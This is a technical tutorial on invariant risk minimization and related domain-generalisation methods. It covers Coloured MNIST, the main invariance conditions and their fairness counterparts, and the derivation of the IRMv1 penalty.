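# Invariant Risk Minimization and Related Methods for Making Models Ignore a Nuisance Attribute

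## What is a nuisance attribute, and why should a model ignore it?

A nuisance attribute is a property of an input that may correlate with the right answer in the training data but should not affect a model's prediction. Examples include the background of a photograph when the task is to name the animal, and the hospital that took a scan when the task is to find a tumour. Ordinary training often produces models that rely on such attributes, and these models fail when the correlation changes. Invariant risk minimization (IRM) is one of several methods that try to prevent this by comparing training data from different sources. CORAL, DANN and domain MixUp have the same aim but impose different conditions on the model.

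### Cows, camels and grass

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky et al., 2019) gives the usual illustration, an image classifier trained to tell cows from camels. In the training images, most cows stand in green pastures and most camels in deserts. The classifier reaches a low training error but mislabels easy pictures of cows on sandy beaches, because it has learned to label green landscapes as cows and beige landscapes as camels.

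Training does not discourage a model from using that rule, because the rule gives the right answer on most of the pictures and a patch of green is easier to detect than the shape of an animal. Knowing where each picture came from could reveal the problem. Suppose that 80% of the cows photographed in one country stand on grass, and 90% in another. The link between cows and grass is strong in both countries but varies in strength, whereas cows look the same in both. The standard practice of merging and shuffling all the data discards this information. Arjovsky and colleagues give the example of MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits. The original images came from different writers under different conditions, and the makers of MNIST shuffled them so that the training and test sets would hold similar mixes of writers.

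The few training pictures of cows on beaches may not correct the rule. Lopez-Paz (2026), one of the inventors of IRM, hypothesizes in a later essay, *Against All Likelihood*, that a network first learns the simple pattern that covers the majority and then memorizes the exceptions one by one. Such a network could classify every training picture correctly and still get new pictures of cows on beaches wrong, so a perfect training score would be weak evidence of which features it uses.

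The camel example is hypothetical, but *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) provides some evidence for the cow example. A commercial image recogniser labelled a cow in an Alpine pasture "cow" with a confidence of 0.99, but "cow" was not among its top five labels for either of two pictures of cows by the sea. The paper's experiment with camera traps, which are fixed, automatically triggered cameras that biologists use to monitor wildlife, is stronger evidence than these three pictures. A classifier trained on images from ten locations mislabelled 19% of new images from those locations and 41% of images from nine other locations, although the animals were of the same species in the same region. Cropping each image to the animal removed most of the scenery and reduced the error rates to 8% and 20%, but the rate was still more than twice as high at the new locations.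 Some of that gap must come from things a crop retains, perhaps the lighting or the type of camera.

### Terms

X is the input, Y is the label that the model should predict, and A is the nuisance attribute. A domain D, which the IRM literature calls an environment, is a subset of the data with its own distribution, such as the photographs from one country. A model f has two parts. The representation Φ turns the input into features, and the head w, often just the last layer of a network, turns the features into a prediction, so that f(X) = w(Φ(X)).

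A loss function ℓ measures how bad a prediction is on one example. The risk of a model in domain d is its expected loss there:

$$R^d(f) = \mathbb{E}\left[\ell(f(X), Y) \mid D = d\right]$$

Nobody can compute an expectation over all possible photographs, so ordinary training minimizes the average loss over the n examples at hand, from all domains together:

$$\hat{R}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f(x_i), y_i)$$

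This is empirical risk minimization (ERM). Neither A nor D appears in the formula, so ERM treats grass and horns differently only if one helps more than the other to predict Y on average.

Arjovsky and colleagues want something else, namely a model whose worst risk over a large set of domains is small, including domains that supplied no training data:

$$R^{\mathrm{OOD}}(f) = \max_{d \in \mathcal{E}_{\mathrm{all}}} R^d(f)$$

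Here "OOD" stands for "out of distribution" and the set under the max contains every domain that the model might meet.

In the cow example, the nuisance attribute is the background and the domain is the country, and both countries contain both backgrounds. In other problems, the attribute and the domain are the same. For example, the hospital that produced a scan can be a nuisance attribute and also the obvious way to divide scans into domains.

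A spurious correlation is a link between A and Y that holds in the training data but may not hold when the model is used. A survey, *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), reserves the word "shortcut" for a model's reliance on such a link. Another, *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024), groups examples by their combination of label and attribute value. Cows and camels on grass and sand make four groups, two large (cows on grass and camels on sand) and two small. A model that relies on the background does well on the large groups, so its average accuracy is good even though it does poorly on the small ones. Researchers therefore often report worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group where the model does worst.

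### Who decides what is a nuisance?

In statistics, a correlation is spurious when it is not causal, but machine learning researchers rarely use the word that way. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, read 287 papers on the subject and found a causal definition in only 12. Far more often, researchers objected to a correlation because it would not generalise to new data (126 papers), was irrelevant to the task (104), could do harm (80), or was not one a human would use (53). Many papers included more than one reason.

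Some of these reasons can apply to an attribute when others don't. Bell and Wang discuss a pneumonia detector that had learned to recognise a metal token which technicians place in the corner of an X-ray. The token's position and the rate of pneumonia both differ between hospitals, so the token helps to predict the disease across those hospitals. All four reasons for ignoring an attribute apply here, since the token is irrelevant to the lungs, no doctor would diagnose from it, and it would mislead the model at a new hospital. The case for ignoring grass is less clear, because cows do mostly stand on grass and a model that ignores this loses some accuracy on ordinary photographs.

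The developer has to judge whether an attribute A is a nuisance based on how people will use the model, because the data alone cannot settle it. The case for ignoring A is strongest when the developer expects its link with the label Y to weaken or reverse in use, or when relying on A would be unfair even if it stayed accurate. Otherwise, ignoring A reduces accuracy with no benefit.

### Generalisation and adaptation

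Unsupervised domain adaptation and domain generalisation differ in what data the developer has from the new domain. Suppose that a developer has labelled scans from four hospitals and wants a model for a fifth. In unsupervised domain adaptation, unlabelled scans from the fifth hospital are available during training, so the method can compare their features with those of the other four. In domain generalisation, the developer has no data from the fifth hospital. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) conclude in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* that the developer must therefore assume that some regularity shared by the training domains will also hold in the new one, and that methods differ in which regularity they assume.

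IRM addresses domain generalisation. DANN matches the distribution of features across domains, a strategy Arjovsky and colleagues class under domain adaptation, although researchers now use it for both problems. The training domains have to differ in some useful way. Two random halves of a shuffled dataset have the same distribution, so comparing them doesn't show what is stable.

### Three ways for training data to mislead

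Wiles, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift*, make the problem more precise by assuming that the world generates images from labels and attributes in a fixed way. A red heart looks the same in training and at test. What changes is how often each combination of label and attribute turns up:

$$p_{\mathrm{train}}(Y, A) \neq p_{\mathrm{test}}(Y, A), \quad \text{while } p(X \mid Y, A) \text{ stays the same}$$

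Their running example is a set of simple images of ellipses, hearts and squares in red, green or blue. The label is the shape and the nuisance attribute is the colour. In the test data, all nine combinations of shape and colour are equally common. The training data can depart from this balance in three ways.

- **Spurious correlation.** Shape and colour go together in training, for instance because most ellipses are blue and most hearts red. Wiles and colleagues build such a training set from all the images that fit the pattern plus N images drawn without regard to it. They require N to be at least 1. With no exceptions at all, the data could not show whether the task is to name the shape or the colour.
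- **Low-data drift.** One colour is rare in training. The model sees plenty of red and green shapes but only N blue ones.
- **Unseen data shift.** This is the same set-up with N = 0. No blue shape appears in training, though at least two other colours do, which gives the model a chance to learn that colour does not matter.

Since p(Y, A) = p(Y | A) p(A), the first shift changes how the label depends on the attribute, and the other two change how common each attribute value is. Any shift involving one label and one attribute is some combination of these.

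The choice of remedy depends on the kind of shift. Reweighting, which resamples or weights the training data so that label and attribute are no longer correlated, can in principle undo a spurious correlation if the developer knows A for each example. It can also give rare blue shapes more weight. It can't help with the third shift, because the training data contains no blue examples.

Wiles and colleagues construct the same shifts in photographs and medical images. Their tumour data come from five hospitals. In the spurious-correlation version, all the tumour-free images come from one set of hospitals and all the tumour images from the rest, apart from the N exceptions. In the unseen-data version, the test images come from hospitals absent from training. The cow on the beach is mainly an example of spurious correlation. Camera traps at new locations are an example of unseen data, though spurious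 correlation may also contribute, since each location has its own mix of species and a classifier can learn to link location with species.

### Coloured MNIST

Photographs make it hard to tell which features a model uses. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore built a small artificial problem, Coloured MNIST, which much of the later literature has adopted as a test case. They make each example in four steps:

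1. Take a handwritten digit. Its class is 0 if the digit is 0 to 4 and 1 if it is 5 to 9.
2. Obtain the label Y by flipping the class with probability 0.25.
3. Obtain a colour value by flipping the label, with a probability that depends on the domain: 0.2 in the first training domain, 0.1 in the second and 0.9 in the test domain.
4. Colour the digit red if the value is 1 and green if it is 0.

The colour is the nuisance attribute. In both training domains red mostly means label 1, and at test it mostly means label 0.

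A model can learn two simple rules. The colour rule predicts 1 for red and 0 for green. It is right whenever step 3 did not flip the value, which is 80% of the time in the first training domain, 90% in the second and 10% in the test domain. The digit rule predicts the class of the digit. It is right whenever step 2 did not flip the class, which is 75% of the time in all three domains.

A model can also combine the digit and the colour. Given the label, the two are independent, so their odds multiply. If the two classes are equally common and the two training domains are equally large, the digit gives odds of 3 to 1 for the class it indicates, and the colour gives odds of 0.85 to 0.15, or about 5.7 to 1. Because the colour is stronger evidence, the best possible classifier for the pooled data predicts the same label as the colour rule on every image. The digit affects only the classifier's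 confidence, which is 94% when digit and colour agree and 65% when they disagree.

The table gives each rule's accuracy and log loss, which is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the rule assigns to the correct label. Each rule uses the probabilities that are correct for the pooled training data. Always answering "50%" would give a log loss of 0.69.

| Rule | Accuracy, training domains 1 and 2 | Accuracy, pooled training data | Accuracy, test | Log loss, pooled training data | Log loss, test |
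|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit alone | 75%, 75% | 75% | 75% | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Colour alone | 80%, 90% | 85% | 10% | 0.42 | 1.72 |
| Both, combined optimally for training | 80%, 90% | 85% | 10% | 0.35 | 1.38 |

ERM minimizes the loss on the pooled training data, so it favours the bottom row, and the networks that Arjovsky and colleagues trained with it scored far below chance at test. The optimization itself did not fail. Giving one training domain more weight than the other would not help either, because colour predicts the label better than the digit does in both domains.

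The training data does contain a hint that colour is unreliable. The accuracy of the colour rule changes from 80% to 90% between the two training domains, while that of the digit rule stays the same. For example, a red 3 has label 1 with probability 57% in the first training domain, 75% in the second and 4% at test, whereas the probability for a 3 of unknown colour is 25% in all three. A method that looks for a prediction rule valid in every training domain can therefore use the difference between the training domains as a reason to discard colour.

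In Coloured MNIST, the domain changes both what the images look like and which label goes with which image. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compare it with six other image datasets used for domain generalisation, in which the domain changes what the images look like but probably not how they are labelled.

The coloured digits also differ from the cows in how well the intended feature can predict the label. The flipping in step 2 limits the digit rule to 75% accuracy, so colour is the better predictor in training. But a model that recognised cows by shape could be right on every picture in every country. If ERM still ends up using the background, the reason must be that grass is easier to learn. Arjovsky and colleagues suggest how this could happen. When a network has more parameters than training examples, many settings of the parameters fit the data perfectly, and the usual training procedures tend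 towards the simplest of them, which may well use the background.

More data should help in the cow example, because only a shape-based rule would make no errors on pictures from enough different places. In Coloured MNIST, more data from the two training domains would only make ERM more likely to rely on colour.

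## What can it mean for a representation to be independent of an attribute?

A method that compares domains has to specify what should be the same in all of them. Researchers use the word "invariant" for at least three different conditions on the representation Φ(X), and a representation can satisfy one of them while failing the others.

### Three conditions

In the formulas below, ⊥ means "is independent of" and the vertical bar means "given".

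- Marginal independence, $\Phi(X) \perp D$: the features have the same distribution in every domain, so nobody could guess from an example's features which domain it came from.
- Class-conditional independence, $\Phi(X) \perp D \mid Y$: the features have the same distribution in every domain among examples with the same label. Cows look alike in both countries, and so do camels, but one country may have more cows.
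- Invariant prediction, $Y \perp D \mid \Phi(X)$: examples with the same features have the same label probabilities in every domain.

CORAL and DANN aim for marginal independence. DANN trains a second network to predict the domain from the features and adjusts Φ until those predictions fail, while CORAL matches only the means and covariances of the features across domains. A class-conditional version of DANN aims for class-conditional independence. Domain MixUp, which trains on blends of images from different domains, does not directly target any of the three.

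IRM aims at invariant prediction, by looking for features on which a single head is optimal in every domain. For the usual losses, the best possible head outputs the expected label given the features. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore restate their condition as

$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid \Phi(X) = h, D = d] = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid \Phi(X) = h, D = d']$$

for every pair of domains d and d′ and every feature value h that occurs in both. With two classes, the expected label is just the probability of class 1, so this is the same as invariant prediction. With a numerical label it is slightly weaker, because only the averages have to agree.

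### The conditions on Coloured MNIST

Coloured MNIST is an example in which the conditions differ. The domains are the two training sets, and we assume that the two classes of digit are equally common. A "high" digit is one from 5 to 9. Each cell of the table gives a probability in the first training domain, then in the second.

| Representation | Marginal independence | Class-conditional independence | Invariant prediction |
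|---|---|---|---|
| Colour alone | Holds: 50% and 50% of images are red | Fails: 80% and 90% of label-1 images are red | Fails: a red image has label 1 with probability 80% and 90% |
| Digit alone | Holds: 50% and 50% of images show a high digit | Holds: 75% and 75% of label-1 images do | Holds: a high digit has label 1 with probability 75% and 75% |
| Digit and colour | Fails: 32.5% and 35% of images show a red high digit | Fails: 60% and 67.5% of label-1 images do | Fails: a red high digit has label 1 with probability 92% and 96% |

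Marginal independence rules out the combination of digit and colour that ERM favours, but it allows colour alone. Colour gives a lower training loss than the digit, so a method that minimizes the loss subject to marginal independence can learn to use only colour, and it would then fail at test time, like ERM.

Unlabelled test images would not reveal the mistake, because half of them are red too. In *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms*, Galstyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues describe how, in general, the features of one class in one domain can match those of the other class in another domain. That happens here because the link between colour and label reverses at test.

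The usual theoretical argument for matching features is a bound on the error in a new domain t, given the error in a training domain s:

$$\mathrm{Error}_t \le \mathrm{Error}_s + \mathrm{Distance}(\Phi(X_s), \Phi(X_t)) + \lambda^*$$

The last term, λ\*, is the lowest total error that any single head on top of Φ can achieve on the two domains. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that λ\* depends on Φ, though developers often treat it as a constant and minimize only the other two terms. If Φ is colour, with the first training domain as s and the test domain as t, the training error is 0.2 and the distance is zero, but the best single head has errors of 0.8 on s and 0.1 on t. So λ\* is 0.9, and the bound on test error is 1.1, which is uninformative because an error rate can't exceed 1. If Φ is the digit, λ\* is 0.5.

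Galstyan and colleagues show that marginal independence implies class-conditional independence if label rates are equal across domains and one head on top of Φ makes no errors in any domain. A representation of an animal's shape might allow such a head, but the 25% label noise in Coloured MNIST rules it out. Galstyan and colleagues also show that a model with no training errors will make no test errors if its features satisfy class-conditional independence across the training and test domains together. This guarantee is stronger, but a developer with no test data can check the independence condition only on the training domains.

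On Coloured MNIST, class-conditional independence and invariant prediction both exclude colour. Arjovsky and colleagues accept that class-conditional matching could in principle solve this problem as well as IRM does, because the mix of digits and the label rates happen to be the same in every domain.

### Why IRM does not require matching features

Wiles and colleagues describe all the domain generalisation methods in their comparison, including IRM, as seeking a representation z that is independent of the attribute:

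$$p(A, z) = p(A)\,p(z)$$

This is marginal independence with the attribute in the role of the domain. DANN and CORAL aim for it, but IRM aims for invariant prediction, and neither property implies the other. Wiles and colleagues argue that a classifier applied to such a z will also be independent of the attribute. That is true of the classifier's output, but the correct label can still depend on the attribute or domain given z, as it does when z is the colour. They are more accurate in their appendix, where they say that IRM requires the optimal classifier to be the same in every domain and present this as an alternative to matching features, which is often too strict.

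Arjovsky and colleagues give a small regression example in which invariant prediction holds and marginal independence fails. The input has two parts, X₁ and X₂. X₁ is a cause of the label and X₂ is an effect of it:

$$X_1 \sim N(0, \sigma^2), \qquad Y = X_1 + N(0, \sigma^2), \qquad X_2 = Y + N(0, 1)$$

Suppose σ² is 10 in the first domain and 20 in the second. The best prediction of Y from X₁ alone is X₁ itself in both domains, so X₁ satisfies IRM's condition. The best coefficient for predicting Y from X₂ alone changes, though only from 0.952 to 0.976. X₁'s values are more spread out in the second domain, so a method that requires the same feature distribution in every domain could not keep X₁ as it is.

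Different label rates cause a similar problem in classification. Suppose that half the animals photographed in one country are cows and 90% in another, and that a model identifies both species perfectly. Its features satisfy invariant prediction but not marginal independence, because the feature "cow" is more common in the second country. If a developer forces the features to match, the model must answer "cow" equally often in both countries. A model that is right on every picture in the first country can then be right on at most 60% in the second, by labelling 50 of every 100 animals "cow" and getting all 10 camels right. (Arjovsky and colleagues use the same label rates but give a ceiling of 20%, which appears to be a slip.)

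### The same conditions in fairness

Fairness researchers use the same three conditions, with a sensitive attribute such as gender in place of D and the model's decision in place of Φ(X). They call marginal independence "independence", class-conditional independence "separation", and invariant prediction "sufficiency". In an example from University of Toronto lecture slides, the decision is whether to show someone an advert aimed at software engineers.

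Independence requires the system to show the advert to the same share of men and women. Under separation, male and female software engineers must be equally likely to see it, and so must men and women who are not software engineers. Under sufficiency, the same share of men and women must be software engineers among people who see the advert, and likewise among people who don't.

Arjovsky and colleagues suggest using groups of people as IRM's domains, so that people with similar relevant features would be treated the same regardless of group. The aim would be sufficiency of the features, but this does not guarantee sufficiency of a yes-or-no decision based on them. The decision puts people with different probabilities of being software engineers in the same category, and the mix of probabilities can differ between groups. If the features satisfy independence or separation, however, so does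 any decision based on them.

When label rates differ between groups, the criteria generally cannot hold together. For a label with two values, each pair conflicts for a different reason:

- Independence and sufficiency can never both hold. If the features were equally common in every group and had the same label probabilities in every group, the label rates would have to be equal too.
- Independence and separation can both hold only if the features carry no information about the label. A feature's frequency in a group is an average of its frequencies among the two labels, weighted by the group's label rates. If the weights differ, the averages agree only when the feature is equally common among both labels.
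- Separation and sufficiency can both hold only if the features determine the label with certainty. This follows from Bayes' rule in terms of odds:

$$\frac{P(Y=1 \mid h, d)}{P(Y=0 \mid h, d)} = \frac{P(h \mid Y=1, d)}{P(h \mid Y=0, d)} \times \frac{P(Y=1 \mid d)}{P(Y=0 \mid d)}$$

Under separation, the first factor on the right is the same in every group, so groups with different label rates have different odds on the left unless that factor is zero or infinite.

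For example, suppose that 20% of the men and 5% of the women on a website are software engineers. A system that shows the advert to 80% of software engineers and 10% of other people, whatever their gender, satisfies separation. But it shows the advert to 24% of men and 13.5% of women. Software engineers make up 67% of the men who see it and 30% of the women who see it.

If label rates are equal, the conflict disappears, and class-conditional independence implies the other two conditions. This is why the digit can satisfy all three in Coloured MNIST.

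### Counterfactual invariance

When label rates differ between domains, the right choice of condition depends on why they differ. Suppose we add a domain to Coloured MNIST in which 70% of the images have label 1, rather than 50%. One way to do this is to make 90% of the digits high and leave the labelling process unchanged. A high digit still has label 1 with probability 75%, so the digit satisfies invariant prediction. But 96% of label-1 images now show a high digit, rather than 75%, so the digit fails class-conditional independence.

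Alternatively, they could collect more label-1 images without changing the mix of digits within each label. The digit then satisfies class-conditional independence but fails invariant prediction, because the probability that a high digit has label 1 rises to 87.5%. In both cases, the digit is the feature the model should use, but it fails marginal independence.

Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, approach the choice of condition by first defining what it means for a model to ignore an attribute. Let X(a) be the input as it would have been if the attribute had taken the value a. A model f is counterfactually invariant to A if

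$$f(X(a)) = f(X(a')) \quad \text{for all values } a \text{ and } a'$$

For instance, a model that rates the sentiment of a sentence should give the same answer if someone changes the gender of the sentence's subject. Developers can test this by editing inputs, but ordinary datasets rarely contain both versions of an example. Veitch and colleagues therefore ask which independence condition a counterfactually invariant model must satisfy in ordinary data, with A in place of D. The answer depends on whether the input causes the label or the label causes the input.

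In an anti-causal problem, the label is a cause of the input, as when a tumour affects what an X-ray shows. A counterfactually invariant model can use only the parts of the input that A does not affect. Those parts depend on the label, so if the label and A are correlated, the model's predictions will usually be correlated with A too. Among patients with the same label, however, the predictions must be independent of A, a condition called class-conditional independence.

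In a causal problem, the input is a cause of the label, as when raters read a product review and judge how helpful it is. Suppose the nuisance attribute is a cheerful tone, and popular products attract both cheerful reviews and generous raters. If the content of a review is independent of the product's popularity, a model that uses only the content will satisfy marginal independence. However, it will not satisfy class-conditional independence. A review with weak content is more likely to have earned a high rating if the product was popular, so among highly rated reviews, weak content is associated with a cheerful tone.

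In the causal case, the attribute and the label must be correlated because of a shared cause. If they are correlated because of how people selected the examples, the model may have to satisfy class-conditional independence instead. Coloured MNIST is a third case, since the label itself determines the colour. In the pooled training data, 67.5% of high digits and 32.5% of low digits are red, so a model that uses only the digit is independent of colour only among images with the same label.

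In experiments by Veitch and colleagues, penalties that enforced a condition not matching the causal structure failed to help or made the model worse. The right condition is necessary for a model to ignore the attribute, but not sufficient. A sentiment model could satisfy it and still use gender, for example if changing the subject from a man to a woman raised the scores of some sentences and lowered those of others by the same amount.

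Veitch and colleagues also warn against treating the attribute in their theorem as a domain label. Changing the gender of a sentence's subject is a specific edit, whereas two domains may differ in many ways at once, including how strongly the attribute and the label are correlated.

Arjovsky and colleagues justify IRM's goal of invariance partly by its link with causation. In their framework, a model is invariant across all possible domains if and only if it predicts from the direct causes of the label. Jiang and Veitch (2022), in *Invariant and Transportable Representations for Anti-Causal Domain Shifts*, object that many real problems are anti-causal, meaning that the input contains effects of the label rather than causes. A model restricted to causes would then have nothing to predict from.

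The causal direction between image and label is not always obvious, even for handwritten digits. Arjovsky and colleagues report the view of Bernhard Schölkopf, a causality researcher, that MNIST is anti-causal because the writer's intention to draw a particular digit produces the pixels. They also give the opposing view that most image classification is causal, because people produce the labels by looking at the images. Their example of a problem that may well be anti-causal is predicting a biopsy result from an X-ray. If a radiologist had labelled the same X-ray by eye, the problem would be causal.

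## How does invariant risk minimization work?

IRM adapts an older statistical method, invariant causal prediction, to inputs such as images. Both methods look for a predictor of the label that works equally well in every training domain. The older method searches through subsets of measured variables, whereas IRM trains a representation.

### Invariant causal prediction

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, set out to find the direct causes of a quantity Y among p measured variables. They start from the fact that if an experimenter disturbs any variables other than Y, the distribution of Y given all its direct causes stays the same. In the linear case, they assume that some set S\* of variables satisfies

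$$Y = \mu + \sum_{k \in S^*} \gamma_k X_k + \varepsilon$$

with the same coefficients and the same noise distribution in every domain, and with noise that is independent of the variables in S\*. Everything else about the variables may change from one domain to the next. The method has three steps:

1. For every subset of the variables, regress Y on that subset and test whether the coefficients and the distribution of the residuals (the prediction errors) are the same in all domains.
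2. Discard the subsets that fail the test.
3. Report the variables that belong to every remaining subset.

In gene-knockout data, for example, one gene's activity varied more in the knockout experiments than in the undisturbed samples, so the empty subset failed. When the regression included a second gene's activity, the difference between the two domains was no longer significant, so the subset containing only the second gene passed.

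The method rarely selects a variable that is not a cause. If the test wrongly rejects a valid subset with probability at most α, then S\* is among the remaining subsets with probability at least 1 − α. When it is, the variables common to all of those subsets must belong to S\*. This holds however few or similar the domains are, but similar domains make the method miss causes. With a single domain, the empty subset passes the test, so the method identifies no causes. Peters and colleagues prove that their method can identify every cause in a linear model with Gaussian noise if, for example, there is a separate experiment on each variable other than Y. A single extra domain is also enough if the noise in all those variables changes at once.

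Domains can come from experiments, but Peters and colleagues also allow an analyst to create them by splitting one dataset according to the value of a variable, as long as that variable is not a direct or indirect effect of Y.

The main practical obstacle is the number of subsets, which is 2^p for p variables, or about a million for 20. An analyst who assumes that Y has at most s causes can reduce this to roughly p^s. *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization* (2025) points out that later methods for learning invariances in general still rely on exhaustive search, explicitly or implicitly.

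Images pose a more basic problem because, as Arjovsky and colleagues argue, causation happens between the objects photographed and not between pixels, so no subset of pixels is a plausible set of causes. IRM therefore replaces the choice of a subset with a learned representation Φ, which can combine the pixels in any way. It also weakens the invariance condition by requiring only that the expected value of Y given the features stay the same across domains, so the amount of noise in Y can differ between them.

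### The objective

IRM chooses a representation Φ and a head w together:

$$\min_{\Phi,\, w} \sum_{d} R^d(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar{w}} R^d(\bar{w} \circ \Phi) \ \text{ for every training domain } d$$

Minimizing the sum favors accurate predictions, as in ERM. The constraint requires w to be the best head for Φ in each domain separately, so retraining the head on one country's photographs alone would not improve the predictions for that country. The problem has two levels because checking the constraint for a single Φ requires solving another minimization problem in every domain.

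To see why the constraint amounts to equal expected labels, consider one feature value h and write m_d(h) for E[Y | Φ(X) = h, D = d]. If the head outputs the number c for this feature value, its expected squared loss in domain d is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(Y - c)^2 \mid h, d\right] = \mathrm{Var}(Y \mid h, d) + \left(m_d(h) - c\right)^2$$

Only the second term depends on c, and it is smallest at c = m_d(h). With two classes and cross-entropy (the log loss), the expected loss is

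$$-m_d(h) \log c - (1 - m_d(h)) \log (1 - c)$$

Its derivative is (c − m_d(h)) / (c(1 − c)), which is also zero at c = m_d(h). A head whose output can be set separately for each feature value should therefore output m_d(h) in domain d. One head can be optimal in two domains only if m_d(h) is the same in both for every feature value h that occurs in both.

The constraint is trivial to satisfy for a feature value that occurs in only one domain. If each hospital's scans carry a distinctive metal token and Φ retains it, no feature value occurs at two hospitals. A flexible head can then make the best predictions for every hospital, so the constraint holds even though the model relies on the token. A representation that ignores the input can also satisfy the constraint if the average label is the same in every domain, but its high loss rules it out.

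### A worked regression example

The regression example from Arjovsky and colleagues shows how much accuracy a model can lose by being invariant. The cause X₁ has variance σ², which is 10 in one training domain and 20 in the other. Y is X₁ plus noise of variance σ², and the effect X₂ is Y plus noise of variance 1. The best coefficient for predicting Y from a single variable is that variable's covariance with Y divided by its own variance. For X₁ this is σ²/σ² = 1. For X₂ it is 2σ²/(2σ² + 1), because Y has variance 2σ².

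When the regression uses both variables, X₁ is known and only the noise in Y remains to be estimated. The difference X₂ − X₁ is equal to that noise plus an error of variance 1, so the best estimate of the noise is the difference multiplied by σ²/(σ² + 1). This gives

$$\hat{Y} = \frac{1}{\sigma^2 + 1} X_1 + \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + 1} X_2$$

| Variables used | Coefficients, σ² = 10 | Coefficients, σ² = 20 | Mean squared error, σ² = 10 and 20 |
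|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ | 1 | 1 | 10, 20 |
| X₂ | 0.952 | 0.976 | 0.95, 0.98 |
| X₁ and X₂ | 0.091 and 0.909 | 0.048 and 0.952 | 0.91, 0.95 |

Only the regression on X₁ has the same coefficients in both domains, and its training error is more than ten times that of the other two. ERM, applied to equal amounts of data from both domains, gives X₁ a coefficient of 0.06 and X₂ one of 0.94. If someone sets X₂ to a million in a new domain, the ERM predictions are wrong by about 940,000, while predictions from X₁ are as good as before. Arjovsky and colleagues count such a domain among those where the model might be used, so in their framework only the regression on X₁ has finite worst-case risk.

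Minimizing the worst risk over the training domains does not help. Arjovsky and colleagues show that, under standard conditions, the solution also satisfies the first-order conditions for minimizing some weighted average of the domain risks. In this example, a weighted average of the two domains behaves like a single domain with σ² between 10 and 20, so the coefficient of X₂ stays between 0.909 and 0.952 whatever the weights.

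Invariant causal prediction fails here too, because it requires the noise in Y to have the same distribution in every domain. The residuals from the X₁ regression have twice the variance in the second domain, so the method rejects X₁. The residual variances from the other two regressions differ by less than 5% between domains. The faster of the two tests that Peters and colleagues propose compares only the means and variances of residuals. With a thousand examples per domain, it would usually accept both of those regressions, and the method would report X₂ as the cause.

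### From the objective to IRMv1

A neural network cannot easily satisfy an exact constraint of this kind. Arjovsky and colleagues reach a version that gradient descent can handle, which they call IRMv1, through a series of changes. They begin by replacing the constraint with a penalty:

$$L(\Phi, w) = \sum_d \left[ R^d(w \circ \Phi) + \lambda \, \mathbb{D}(w, \Phi, d) \right]$$

Here 𝔻 measures how far the head w is from being optimal in domain d, and λ sets the importance of invariance relative to accuracy.

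For a linear head and squared loss, the best head in domain d has a formula:

$$w_\Phi^d = \mathbb{E}_d\left[\Phi(X)\Phi(X)^\top\right]^{-1} \mathbb{E}_d\left[\Phi(X) Y\right]$$

The obvious penalty is the squared distance between w and this best head, but it behaves badly. Take the regression example with features X₁ and cX₂, where the number c controls how much of X₂ the representation lets through, and set w = (1, 0), so that the model predicts from X₁ alone. The ideal value of c is 0. When c is small, the best head makes up for the shrunken feature with a very large weight on it, and the squared distance is

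$$\left(\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + 1}\right)^2 \left(1 + \frac{1}{c^2}\right) \quad \text{for } c \neq 0$$

The penalty grows without limit as c approaches 0 and then drops to zero at exactly c = 0. Gradient descent would move c away from the right answer. (Arjovsky and colleagues say that the penalty approaches zero as c becomes large. The formula gives a limit of 0.83 for σ² = 10, but the direction of the gradient is the same.)

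The matrix inverse causes the trouble, so Arjovsky and colleagues remove it. The best head satisfies the "normal equations" E[ΦΦᵀ]w = E[ΦY], and the new penalty measures how badly w violates them:

$$\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{lin}}(w, \Phi, d) = \left\| \mathbb{E}_d\left[\Phi(X)\Phi(X)^\top\right] w - \mathbb{E}_d\left[\Phi(X) Y\right] \right\|^2$$

In the example, this is c²σ⁴, which equals 100c² in the first domain and 400c² in the second. It is smooth, and gradient descent leads to c = 0.

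This penalty can shrink without the model becoming any more invariant. Halving all the features and doubling the weights in the head leaves the predictions unchanged but cuts the penalty to a quarter, and repeating this can make the penalty arbitrarily small. Arjovsky and colleagues prevent this by fixing the head in advance and training only Φ. In principle, this loses no generality, because Φ can absorb any invertible change to the head.

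The fixed head can even be the number 1, with Φ producing a single output that serves as the prediction. This seems too simple to detect anything, but Arjovsky and colleagues prove that it is enough for linear models with a convex, differentiable loss. Let v be the vector of coefficients that a linear model applies to the input. Some representation with a common optimal head produces v if and only if

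$$v^\top \nabla R^d(v) = 0 \quad \text{for every domain } d$$

In words, multiplying all the predictions by a number slightly above or below 1 would not reduce the loss in any domain, to first order. For squared loss, the condition is that E[f(X)²] = E[f(X)Y] in every domain. A model f = aX₁ + bX₂ in the regression example satisfies it when

$$\sigma^2\left[(a+b)^2 + b^2 - a - 2b\right] + b^2 = 0$$

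For a single value of σ², the solutions (a, b) form an ellipse, and the best regression for that domain lies on it. If the equation holds for two different values of σ², then both b² and the bracket must be zero. Two domains therefore leave only two possible models, the X₁ rule (a = 1, b = 0) and a model that always predicts zero (a = 0, b = 0). The X₁ rule has the lower loss, since always predicting zero gives errors of 20 and 40.

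The last step extends the penalty to other losses. For a one-output model with squared loss, the violation of the normal equation is half the derivative of the risk with respect to the head, evaluated at w = 1. Other convex losses have such a derivative too, so IRMv1 uses its square:

$$\min_\Phi \sum_d \left[ R^d(\Phi) + \lambda \left( \frac{\partial}{\partial w} R^d(w \cdot \Phi) \Big|_{w=1} \right)^2 \right]$$

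If the model has several outputs, the same w multiplies all of them.

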